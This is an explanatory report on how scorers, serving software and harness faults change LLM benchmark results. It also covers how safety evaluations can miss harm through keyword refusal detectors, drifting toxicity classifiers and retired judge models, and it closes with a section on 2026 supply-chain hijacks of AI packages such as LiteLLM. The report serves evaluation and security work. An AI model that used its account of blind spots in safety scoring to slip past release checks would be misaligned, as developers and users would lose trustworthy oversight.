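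### Re-scoring 3,751 models

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the old scorer with Math-Verify, a package it had written for the purpose, and re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted to the leaderboard. The replacement took three lines of code. On average, a model was credited with 61 more correct answers, which raised its score by 4.66 points. The gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93 points), probably because many answers there are sets or matrices. A few models gained nearly 90 points in these subjects.

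The ranking changed because some models gained far more than the average of 4.66 points. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because they usually put the answer in a box that the old scorer couldn't read. The scores of Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled. Hugging Face had first noticed the problem because these models scored so much lower than their developers reported.

The top 20 in mathematics changed almost completely, and NVIDIA's AceMath models took the lead. In the overall ranking, which combined mathematics with other tests, some models rose by 200 places or more, but the top four kept their places. Someone using the old list to choose a model for mathematics could have missed the best ones.

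Like Math-Verify, the Qwen developers' scorer avoids most of these mistakes. Math-Verify's own documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Math-Verify* page, compares three scorers on the MATH dataset. The harness's scorer gave 8.02%, the Qwen scorer 12.88% and Math-Verify 13.28%.

The new package, Math-Verify, reads a percentage as a fraction, so 100% becomes 1. This is mathematically correct, but the reference answer to a question about percentages may omit the percent sign. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a problem whose reference answer was 10. The model answered "10%", which Math-Verify read as 0.1 and marked wrong. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) notes that Math-Verify's behaviour also changed between the versions the Skywork team tried. When Ecosyste.ms recorded the state of the package's repository, the code had not changed for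 12 months and 11 issues were open.

### Three scorers for the same replies

The leaderboard's old scorer made mistakes in both finding and comparing answers. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, a blog post from May 2026, estimates how much each step can affect a score. The researchers gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B each of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 test eight times and kept the 4,000 replies.

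Their prompt asked the model to end with a line that began "Answer:". But Qwen3's training had taught it to put the final answer in a box, and it often did only that. The researchers marked the replies with three scorers:

- The answer-line scorer looked for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters, tidied the notation and checked whether the text matched the reference.
- The box-reading scorer did the same, but looked for a box if it found no such line.
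- Math-Verify used its own rules to find the answer and then tested whether the two expressions were mathematically equal.

| Model and test | Answer-line scorer | Box-reading scorer | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |

Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 varies by up to 77.8 points depending on how answers are extracted and compared. Extracting answers from boxes accounts for 59.6 points (2,384 of the 4,000 replies), or about 77% of the difference. Replacing the text comparison with Math-Verify accounts for the other 18.2 points (728 replies), or about 23%. Math-Verify typically recovered correct answers written in a different form from the reference, such as 0.5 for 1/2 and 2√2 for √8.

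Results on AIME, a school mathematics competition, support this explanation. AIME answers are whole numbers, which people rarely write in more than one way, so a better method of comparing answers should make little difference. Switching from the box-reading scorer to Math-Verify raised the AIME score by only 2.5 points.

The division between the two steps is approximate. Math-Verify also uses different rules to find answers, so some of the 18.2 points may come from extraction. The division also depends on the order of the changes. If the researchers had improved the comparison first, it could have helped only with replies that had an answer line, and its share would have looked smaller.

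The highest score isn't necessarily the right one either. Math-Verify accepts *x*² − 2*x* + 1 when the reference answer is (*x* − 1)², because the expressions are equal. If the problem was to factor *x*² − 2*x* + 1, a model could get the mark by repeating the question. Such problems are probably too rare to explain much of the difference in scores, but a looser comparison can accept wrong answers along with the correct ones that a stricter comparison would reject.

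### The software that runs the model

Re-scoring the same replies isolates the scorer's effect. A serving framework can change the replies. Two studies from 2026 ran the same models in several frameworks to measure this.

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five frameworks against Hugging Face's transformers library, testing five models on four benchmarks. The hardware and prompts were the same, and the models always chose the most likely token. The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on GSM8K. It scored 78.47% with transformers and 61.87% with Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer.

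Much of that gap came from two of Ollama's default settings. One added a start-of-text marker to the prompt, even when the researchers had told Ollama to leave the prompt alone. The other applied a penalty that made the model less likely to repeat tokens, a poor choice for arithmetic because calculations often have to repeat numbers. In separate tests, removing the marker raised the score by 7.35 points and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.67.

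The remaining differences came from rounding and had no consistent direction. Computers round the results of long sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

Most of the gaps were much smaller than 16.6 points. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median difference between the highest and lowest scores was about 3.3 points. Pape and colleagues also compared each framework's ranking of the models with the ranking from the transformers library. The rankings matched in 19 of 20 comparisons, and in the other, two models with similar scores swapped places.

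Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, tested three much smaller models, with about a billion parameters each, on six benchmarks. They found that even a thin layer of software could change the scores. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models, ran the same copy of Meta's Llama model through the same underlying code as the reference set-up and differed only in how it prepared the prompt. Llama's results still shifted by an average of 4.9 points, while those of Google's Gemma model shifted by 0.2 points.

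Default settings made the differences larger. By default, vLLM stopped a reply after 16 tokens and Hugging Face's software after 20, while Ollama set no limit. A model that explains its reasoning before it answers can't finish in 16 tokens. Masoudian and colleagues estimate that the frameworks themselves caused about 39% of the variation between frameworks at their default settings, and that the settings and random choices during generation caused the rest. The estimate depends on the order in which the researchers added these influences to their analysis. Ollama also used a converted copy of each model, which may have added small differences.

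A score can also stay nearly the same when many individual answers change. If a new framework turns ten right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right on a 100-question test, the score falls by only two points, although 18 questions are marked differently. In the comparison where Pape and colleagues found the largest gap, Ollama and the transformers library gave different answers to 27% of the GSM8K questions. These changes matter to anyone who studies which questions a model gets wrong.

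Readers of a paper often can't find out which framework produced a score. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers whose authors had run language models themselves. Of the 2,257 that offered no code, only 36% named the software. Among 200 frameworks and services for running models, 44 had also gone six months without code changes, and 43 of those were programs that users install themselves.

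### Eight cybersecurity benchmarks

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) examined every stage of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, from the wording of the prompt to the final average. They ran ten models on 48,662 questions and found 15 kinds of problem, with at least two in each benchmark.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on the SecEval benchmark. The test program limited replies to five tokens, but Microsoft's Azure service, which ran the model, rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The scorer then searched the error messages for the letters of the correct options and occasionally found them. Raising the limit to 16 tokens brought the score to 81.4%.

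A different fault gave Google's Gemma 4 a perfect score. On a task about the causes of security flaws, the scorer could read only two of the model's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the scorer left unreadable answers out of the total, so it reported 100%. Counting all 1,000 would have given 0.2%, an equally misleading score. When the researchers changed the prompt and the scorer to make the answers readable, Gemma 4 scored 70.9%.

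The researchers then ran all the benchmarks through their own harness, with consistent settings and a language model to mark the answers. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. GPT-5.4 never moved more than one place, although this comparison seems to leave out the failed SecEval run.

The change was greatest on MMLU's computer security questions, where the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47. A correlation of −1 would mean the order had completely reversed. All four models that developers had adapted for cybersecurity fell by three to seven places. A company that chose one of them because of its original rank might have done better with a general model.

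This set has only 100 questions, so chance could have affected the results. To test this, the researchers redrew the questions at random 5,000 times. Every shift of three places or more, on any of the benchmarks, kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws. A second marking model agreed with the first on 99.6% of verdicts. The researchers didn't measure how much the scores would vary if the models answered again.

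### Failures recorded as successes

A fault can also shift every model's score in the same direction. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) describes a harness that the two authors built to compare AI agents on machine-learning research tasks. They wrote one part in the programming language Python and the other in Go. The two parts treated a value differently, and a default setting in one replaced the verdict the other had computed. As a result, the harness recorded every failed script as a success.

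The developers had tested the parts separately and together and inspected the output, but found nothing wrong. They discovered the fault only by examining the database in detail. They don't report how much it changed the results, and the example comes from a single system. On a simple success rate, however, an agent whose scripts failed 40% of the time would score 100%, the same as an agent whose scripts always worked. The worst agents would gain the most, and the measure could no longer distinguish them from the best.

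Gilda and Gilda also describe a false alarm. Their agents' scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best published result because the agents kept choosing the same text-processing model, which could do no better. The repeated score had looked like a fault in the harness. A suspicious score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the software is broken.

### How large are ordinary differences?

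Studies of faulty components report the most dramatic cases. In Berriche and colleagues' audit, the largest effect of an extraction rule was 79.7 points, but the median among the eight affected models was 1.3. For the choice between comparing probabilities and reading a written answer, the largest effect was 40.9 points and the median was 2.8.

*dQwen3.5* (2026) reports similar findings. Its developers rewrote a harness, used it to test other teams' models, and compared the results with 18 published scores. The median difference was about two points, but scores on two programming tests differed by about 13 because the original teams had generated or processed the replies differently.

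Some apparent differences are due to chance. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, tried several prompts and settings with one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences weren't statistically significant. With 198 questions, a score of 77% from a single run has a standard error of about three points, so chance alone could explain a range of this size.

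Epoch AI found more errors in the services that run open models for other people. Some returned empty replies or cut replies off early. Others refused requests when they were busy, and the researchers counted those refusals as wrong answers in this experiment. Problems were more common with newer models, which people most want to compare.

### Faults and conventions

Two scores can differ even when no program is broken. One way to tell whether there is a fault is to ask whether the developers would defend the mark after reading the model's reply. Nobody would defend giving GPT-5.4 marks for letters in an error message, or recording a failed script as a success, so these are faults, and the corrected score is better for any purpose.

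The MMLU programs are a different case, because each measures something a researcher might reasonably want to know. Comparing probabilities shows whether a model ranks the right option highest, while reading its reply shows whether it gives that answer in practice. Which method gives the higher score depends on the model. On RedSage-Bench, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, Gemma 4 scored 86.6% by probabilities and 45.7% by written answers, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by probabilities and 85.9% by written answers. Berriche and colleagues also see more than one defensible way to handle partial credit, unreadable answers and answer extraction. Such choices affect safety tests too. In *SafetyRepro* (2026), one model's scores on a truthfulness test differed by 21.7 points between three packages that each scored something different.

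Tests of AI agents depend on another convention, the choice of scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. The standard scaffold is better for comparing models, and the developer's own gives a better idea of what users can achieve.

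Averaging is only one way to combine test results, and choosing another can change which models rank highest. Gilda and Gilda ranked 54 models on a HELM leaderboard by their average over ten tests, and then by their worst result on any one test. The two top fives had no models in common.

The answer-line scorer is somewhere between a fault and a convention. Qwen3-8B's prompt included an instruction to write an answer line, so a test of following instructions could fairly penalise a reply without one. But a score of 18.55% under the heading "mathematics" gives readers a false impression of the model's ability. Berriche and colleagues checked their eight benchmarks and found that none was meant to test formatting.

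An unexpected ROUGE score is especially hard to explain, because it may come from a faulty package or from a different but legitimate setting. Even a correctly calculated score can miss factual errors. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a summary can share most of its words with the reference and still get a date wrong.

An undisclosed convention can mislead readers as much as a fault. According to *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), researchers almost never report how they configured the program that checked the answers.

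### What survives when all models share a scorer?

Using one scorer for every model prevents the kind of confusion that surrounded LLaMA, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose a scorer never accepts a wrong answer but rejects some correct ones. A model's score is then

*s* = *a* × *r*

where *a* is the share of questions the model answers correctly and *r* is the share of its correct answers that the scorer accepts. Take one model that answers 90% correctly and another that answers 70%. If *r* is 0.5 for both, they score 45% and 35%. The scores are much too low, but the better model is still ahead. If *r* is 0.5 for the better model and 0.9 for the other, they score 45% and 63%, and the order is wrong.

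The order is therefore reliable if the models write their answers in similar ways, or if the gap between them is large enough to outweigh the difference in *r*. Models from different developers often write their answers differently. The leaderboard used the same scorer for all 3,751 models, but it rejected far more correct answers from DeepSeek models than from others. Models in the same family can differ too. On MATH-500, Qwen3-14B scored 16.5 points above Qwen3-8B with the answer-line scorer, but 1.8 points below it with Math-Verify.

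A faulty component is less likely to distort comparisons between slightly different versions of one model. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* tested nine ways of storing a model's intermediate results on the same 200 problems. All nine versions lost the same mark because of how Math-Verify read "10%", so the differences between their scores were unaffected.

Training can remove this similarity by changing how a model writes. The researchers who tested Qwen3-8B with three scorers had also trained a version of it to reason more briefly. This version followed the prompt's instruction about the answer line much more often than the original did. On MATH-500, it scored 66.4 points higher than the original with the answer-line scorer, 7.6 points higher with the box-reading scorer and 3.4 points lower with Math-Verify. Each comparison followed good practice by using the same scorer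 for both versions, but the apparent effect of training still ranged from a huge improvement to a small decline, depending on the scorer.

The researchers traced most of the decline to Math-Verify, which couldn't read some answers, such as names and letters, that were on an answer line without a box. When they added a second pass to read those answers, the trained version gained 3.2 points and the original gained at most 0.7, leaving less than one point between them.

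## Can the same faults mislead a safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation tests whether a model does something harmful, such as insulting people, relying on stereotypes or helping with a dangerous request. It uses the same kinds of data loaders, prompts and scorers as a mathematics test, so it can go wrong in the same ways. The consequences can be more serious because developers may use the results to decide whether to release a model. A fault that hides harmful answers makes the model look safe, so people have little reason to question the score.

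### Six models and four safety tests

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, describes two such faults in unusual detail. The study asked whether a model's safety scores still hold when the model works as an agent inside a scaffold. It tested six models as they stood in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,617 items from four benchmarks:

- BBQ (800 questions) tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about a short passage.
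- TruthfulQA (817 questions) tests whether it repeats common misconceptions.
- A sycophancy test (500 questions) measures how often it agrees with a user's opinion to please them.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 requests, which the study treats as one benchmark) include 125 requests that a model should refuse and 375 that it should answer, many of which only sound dangerous.

Each model answered every item directly and through three scaffolds. In the first, called ReAct, the model could reason in steps and use simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer. In the third, called map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered them separately and combined the results. Gringras excluded 2,696 of the resulting 62,808 records and analysed the remaining 60,112.

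Most of the excluded records were 2,000 answers to the sycophancy test that the service had silently generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Another 66 contained the prompt for a different question.

Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when they answered directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. At least part of the map-reduce drop seems to come from the way the test worked. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually left out the answer options when it split a question into smaller ones. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions and five models. Four models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, but Llama 4 recovered nothing.

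### The pronoun "I"

The two faults occurred in a smaller follow-up, which tried three existing packages for building AI agents: CrewAI, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Gringras wrote a new scorer for the follow-up, later and under more time pressure than the main scorer.

The first fault affected a control test with two answer options, A and B. The test covered factual knowledge about AI, had no safety content, and was meant to show whether a scaffold disrupted a model's performance in general.

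When the scorer couldn't find an answer in the expected form, it used a search pattern that accepted any capital letter standing alone. If a reply began "I can determine that...", the scorer recorded the pronoun "I" as the model's choice. Since "I" was never the right option, the model lost the mark even if it later gave the correct answer.

This affected the packages very unequally. Replies through CrewAI averaged one character, usually just the answer letter, while replies through the Agents SDK averaged 765 characters. The scores differed by 48 percentage points. When Gringras restricted the pattern to the letters A to E, the gap fell to 15 points, which he also attributes to the replies' format. Even the repaired pattern could match the word "A" at the start of a sentence as an answer.

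The main scorer didn't have this fault because it accepted only letters that were options for that benchmark. It did depend on another small rule, taking the last valid letter in a reply. Because Llama 4 often discusses several options before choosing one, this rule raised its measured accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0% in one set of BBQ runs.

### A bias test without its answer options

The second fault was in the data loader for BBQ. Some BBQ passages deliberately leave out the information needed to answer the question. For example, a passage might mention Robert and Margaret but not which of them did something, with the options "Robert", "Not answerable" and "Margaret". A model that picks one of the people may be relying on a stereotype, so the test measures how often models choose the "unknown" option. In the main study, models chose it for 96.8% of these questions when they answered directly.

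BBQ stores the answer options separately from the question. The main pipeline added them to the prompt, but the follow-up's loader sent only the question. The models had no "unknown" option to choose, so the scorer recorded a 0% rate of "unknown" answers for all four models in this part of the study, with all three packages. The packages therefore appeared to have made the models far more biased.

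With a different scorer, leaving out the options can make a model look better. In a separate experiment, Gringras deliberately rewrote 60 BBQ questions without options and had a language model judge the replies. The average score rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. Unlike the scorer in the follow-up, this judge could give credit to a model that said in its own words that the passage didn't contain the answer.

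Gringras found both faults by reading the exact prompts and replies and checking how many answers the scorer could use. Gringras also repeated the main analysis with hundreds of combinations of statistical choices, but this check can't detect a misread answer because every combination uses the same faulty scores.

Neither fault affected the 60,112 main results, and two examples from one project don't show how common such mistakes are. Both faults made models look worse than they were, which may have made them easier to discover. If the loader's fault had produced an "unknown" rate of 100% instead of 0%, it could have been mistaken for a success.

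### Counting refusals by keyword

Many safety tests check whether a model refused a request. A keyword detector does this by looking for phrases such as "I can't help with that". It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't assess the rest of the reply. It can count a reply as a refusal when the model writes "I can't recommend this, but here is how it works" and then gives full instructions. It can also miss a refusal whose wording isn't on its list.

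An earlier version of Gringras's study used a detector of this kind, although the original plan specified a language model as the judge. The later version used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge the same 11,622 replies to XSTest and OR-Bench. The two methods had an agreement score of only 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The choice of method would have changed four of the study's five exploratory findings. With the detector, DeepSeek's model seemed to become 14.2 points less strict on borderline requests, but with the judge it became 3.6 points stricter. The detector flagged leaked information in the intermediate steps of 160 of 407 cases, and the judge in 18. A 28.6-point drop in one measure of agreement disappeared, and a division of the models into three types of safety behaviour held up only for clear-cut requests. The only finding that stayed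 much the same was that map-reduce made models refuse fewer harmless requests, with a drop of 15.3 points using the detector and 13.7 using the judge.

The judge is probably closer to the truth, but its verdicts can be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 checked a sample of them and agreed with 94.7%. GPT-5.2 checked a much smaller sample of 50 replies from the same benchmark, and the agreement score was only 0.49. A stronger test would have people grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

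### How the Perspective API changed

Researchers can read a keyword list, but Google's Perspective API, a hosted toxicity classifier, shows users only a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in another 29.

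Jigsaw retrained the underlying model from time to time, often without telling users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of about 100,000 sentences. Its creators had split each sentence in two and scored both halves by September 2020. Researchers give a language model the first half, called the prompt, and measure how toxic its continuation is. When Pozzobon's team rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

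Stanford's HELM used these prompts to compare 37 models. It scored each model's text once, when the model was added, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved text in April 2023, about six months after HELM's release. The share of toxic replies changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models hardly moved.

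The newer version was usually more lenient, so a model tested later could look safer than an identical model tested earlier. The same problem affects research on reducing toxicity. UDDIA, a method other researchers had published only months before, had a worst-case toxicity score of 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its text, the score was 23.6%. Anyone who compared a new method's fresh scores with UDDIA's published score could have mistaken the change in the scorer for progress.

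Some of Perspective's errors don't depend on the version. It scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation omits. A long reply that becomes abusive near the end could therefore get a low score. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A model that insulted people in Hindi could pass a test it would fail if it used the same insults in English.

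Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, which is only weeks away as of early December. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas after February, and it isn't helping users move to another tool. The shutdown should cause an obvious failure, since programs that call the service will no longer get a score. But the failure could go unnoticed if a program records a missing score as zero, which means "not toxic" on Perspective's scale.

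Once the service closes, researchers won't be able to check old results by scoring the text again. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which researchers can still use as a fixed reference for existing data, but not to test a new model's replies.

Switching to another hosted service could repeat the problem. OpenAI's free moderation service uses the name "omni-moderation-latest", and the model behind that name can change. Researchers can avoid this by downloading an open classifier and keeping the exact version, but it may still be inaccurate. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, while Perspective covers 18.

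### When a judge model is retired

Language models that grade answers also have limited lifetimes. OpenAI lists each of its models as active, deprecated (still available, but with an announced retirement) or shut down. Users can often choose between a dated name, which refers to one fixed version, and a general name, which the company can point to a newer version. The dated name is better for repeating a test, but it stops working when the company retires that version.

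According to *Clarification needed*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, the August 2025 versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini are due to shut down on 11 December 2026. A user asked whether the general name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working afterwards, and which model it would refer to. Anyone who uses GPT-5 mini as a judge needs to know this, because their program may keep running with a different judge.

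Google announced one such switch in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*. Its "-latest" name would refer to the newer model from 6 March 2026, and the older model would shut down three days later. Users who read the notice could prepare, but a program with the "-latest" name in its settings would have kept running through the switch without an error.

Even an exact model name may not guarantee which model answers. TrustList's *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash API calls reroute to newer models* reports that since 1 December 2026 Google has answered requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash. TrustList is a secondary source, so anyone who depends on the model should check which one replies. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026), a test of whether models keep to a requested point of view, used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge as recently as October. If the report is right, a researcher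 who runs the same code in December will get grades from a different model.

An error message would be better for measurement than a silent switch to another model. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, a student whose bachelor's thesis relied on that model reported that requests had begun to fail with a message that it was no longer available. This disrupted the student's work but didn't add another model's answers to the data.

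### When an error hides harm

Suppose a company will release a model only if less than 5% of its answers to a set of risky requests are harmful. The company collects 1,000 answers, of which 80 (8%) are harmful. The scorer misses 40% of these and finds only 48, so the model passes with a measured rate of 4.8%.

More generally, the reported rate is

*reported* = *h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*

where *h* is the true share of harmful answers, *m* is the share of harmful answers that the scorer misses, and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. In the example, *f* is zero. If it were 1%, the scorer would also flag about nine harmless answers, and the reported rate would be 5.7%. The model would then fail, but only because one mistake had partly cancelled the other.

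How bad a scorer has to be to change the decision depends on how close the model is to the limit. With no false alarms, the figures for a 5% limit are:

| True share of harmful answers | Share the scorer must miss to bring the result down to 5% |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 9% |
| 6% | 17% |
| 8% | 38% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 75% |

Missed harm is also harder to discover than false alarms. If the company's reviewers read all 48 answers that the scorer flagged, they will find that all are harmful and may conclude that the scorer works well. The mistakes are among the 952 answers it passed, 32 of which are harmful. If the reviewers read 50 of the passed answers at random, they have about a 17% chance of finding no harmful ones.

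In tests of dangerous abilities, a correct answer is the worrying result. A scorer that rejects correct answers, as mathematics scorers often do, would therefore make a dangerous model look less capable. A developer has a good reason to investigate a score that seems too low on an ordinary benchmark, but a low score on a test of dangerous abilities allows the developer to proceed with the model.

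Unreadable answers can also change a result. Gringras calculated scores twice, first counting such answers as unsafe and then leaving them out. On the multiple-choice tests, the ReAct scaffold lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.6 points with the first method and raised it by 0.6 with the second. Counting unreadable answers as unsafe is the more cautious choice for a release decision, but it can make a model look dangerous because its answers are badly formatted.

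### Could such an error affect a release?

None of these studies describes a company releasing a model because of a faulty scorer. They show that scoring errors can be large enough to change a decision, but a release usually depends on more than one score. Developers run several tests, ask people to try to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming), and have experts review the results. Red-teamers and experts who read full replies can notice things that a search pattern misses.

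Gringras also argues against basing a release decision on a single combined score. The study estimated how reliably an average over its four benchmarks and four set-ups would distinguish safer models from less safe ones. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The interval is so wide partly because the calculation could include only five models. This result gives a company little reason to trust a combined score, though it doesn't prove that such a score is useless.

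Multiple safety tests protect more when their errors are more independent. Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three pass it is 0.1%. If the errors all come from one shared scorer, the chance is still 10%, and the scorer is a single point of failure even though the company can list three separate tests.

Hartmann and colleagues found Perspective in data filters, in benchmarks and in red-teaming, where researchers used it to flag potentially offensive inputs. If Perspective doesn't detect a kind of abuse, that abuse can stay in the training data and then go unnoticed when Perspective is also used to grade the finished model. Human red-teaming is a more independent check when people read the replies themselves than when a classifier selects which ones they see.

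The evidence is weakest for the most serious risks. Gringras tested bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, but not deliberate deception by a model or help with weapons or cyberattacks. Some developers already test dangerous abilities with scaffolds, which avoids one weakness of ordinary benchmarks, but outsiders usually can't inspect the scorers. A small fault seems unlikely to hide a large, obvious danger from several teams. It is more likely to matter when a model is close to a limit and decision-makers see only the final percentage.

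## What has happened when AI packages were hijacked?

Attackers hijacked at least four widely used AI packages in 2026, one of them twice. In a hijack, someone publishes a malicious version of a genuine package without its developers' permission, and users receive it through an ordinary installation or update. The attackers mostly wanted credentials (passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems). All the hijacked packages whose history is well documented were active projects, so poor maintenance can't fully explain the hijacks.

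### Two earlier cases

PyTorch's developers publish an experimental "nightly" build every day. In December 2022, this build needed a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own server. They hadn't reserved the name on PyPI, so somebody else could upload a malicious package under that name without breaking into a PyTorch account. The installation program installed the PyPI package instead of the real one. From 25 to 30 December, people who installed the nightly build on Linux got the malicious package, which copied files from their home folders, including login keys. PyTorch's developers then renamed their package and reserved the new name on PyPI. The stable version of PyTorch, which most people use, never needed the package.

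In December 2024 attackers exploited a weakness in the automated release process of Ultralytics, a company whose software recognises objects in images. The first malicious version was available for about 12 hours and used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Users reported the problem because the package contained code that wasn't in the project's GitHub repository. PyPI published an analysis of the attack the following week. By then the attackers had released two more malicious versions, using a publishing token that the developers hadn't revoked.

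### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM lets a program use many companies' language models through a single interface. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, it has more than 95 million downloads a month. Other AI packages depend on it, such as MLflow, which records machine-learning experiments. Users often give LiteLLM their keys for several AI services, so a thief who gets into one installation may find many credentials.

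The attackers got in through Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. A criminal group called TeamPCP had already compromised it, along with several other projects that Datadog Security Labs traced. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their automated build system without pinning its version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives two further causes: every step of the build ran in the same environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could therefore read credentials it didn't need.

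On 24 March the attackers used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the added code searched for, including login keys, database passwords and credentials for cloud services, where companies rent computing power and storage. In the second version, the code ran every time Python started, even if the user's program didn't use LiteLLM.

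According to Integrity360, a bug in the malicious code crashed a researcher's computer, which helped expose the attack. Willison (2026), in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*, writes that Callum McMahon reported the code to PyPI after using Anthropic's Claude to confirm what it was. Proulx (2026), in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, found that the attackers tried to slow the response by using a stolen GitHub account to close the public report of the problem. They also made public 70 private repositories at BerriAI, the company that develops LiteLLM.

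Sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, put it at about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts it at about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload to the quarantine, when PyPI blocked further installations. The first user report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes.

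PyPI's figure is probably the best, because its staff run the registry and imposed the quarantine. The 40-minute figure also seems too short for the number of downloads. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or at most about 2,000 times a minute, so 40 minutes would normally bring only about 80,000 downloads, even if everyone got a malicious version. This is a rough check, because traffic varies during the day.

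PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time were unpinned. Since download counts include automatic reinstallations, there were probably far fewer than 119,000 victims. People who used LiteLLM's official ready-made server image were safe because its developers had pinned the dependencies.

Three days later the same campaign reached telnyx, a package for telephone services. Its malicious versions were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

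### From LiteLLM to Mercor

One of the affected companies was Mercor, a $10 billion startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, separates what the company confirmed from what others claimed.

Mercor confirmed that it had suffered a security breach and was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. It said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were working on it. It didn't say what the intruders had taken.

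Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If the samples are genuine, Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but it's unclear how much or how the group got it. Security researchers at Wiz believed that TeamPCP had recently begun to work with Lapsus$, which could explain how Lapsus$ got the data. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's questions about the group's claims. Other unconfirmed reports suggested that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects.

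Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor after the breach. A customer might do this as a precaution while it checks whether its plans have leaked, so the pause isn't evidence that anyone stole Meta's data, let alone altered it.

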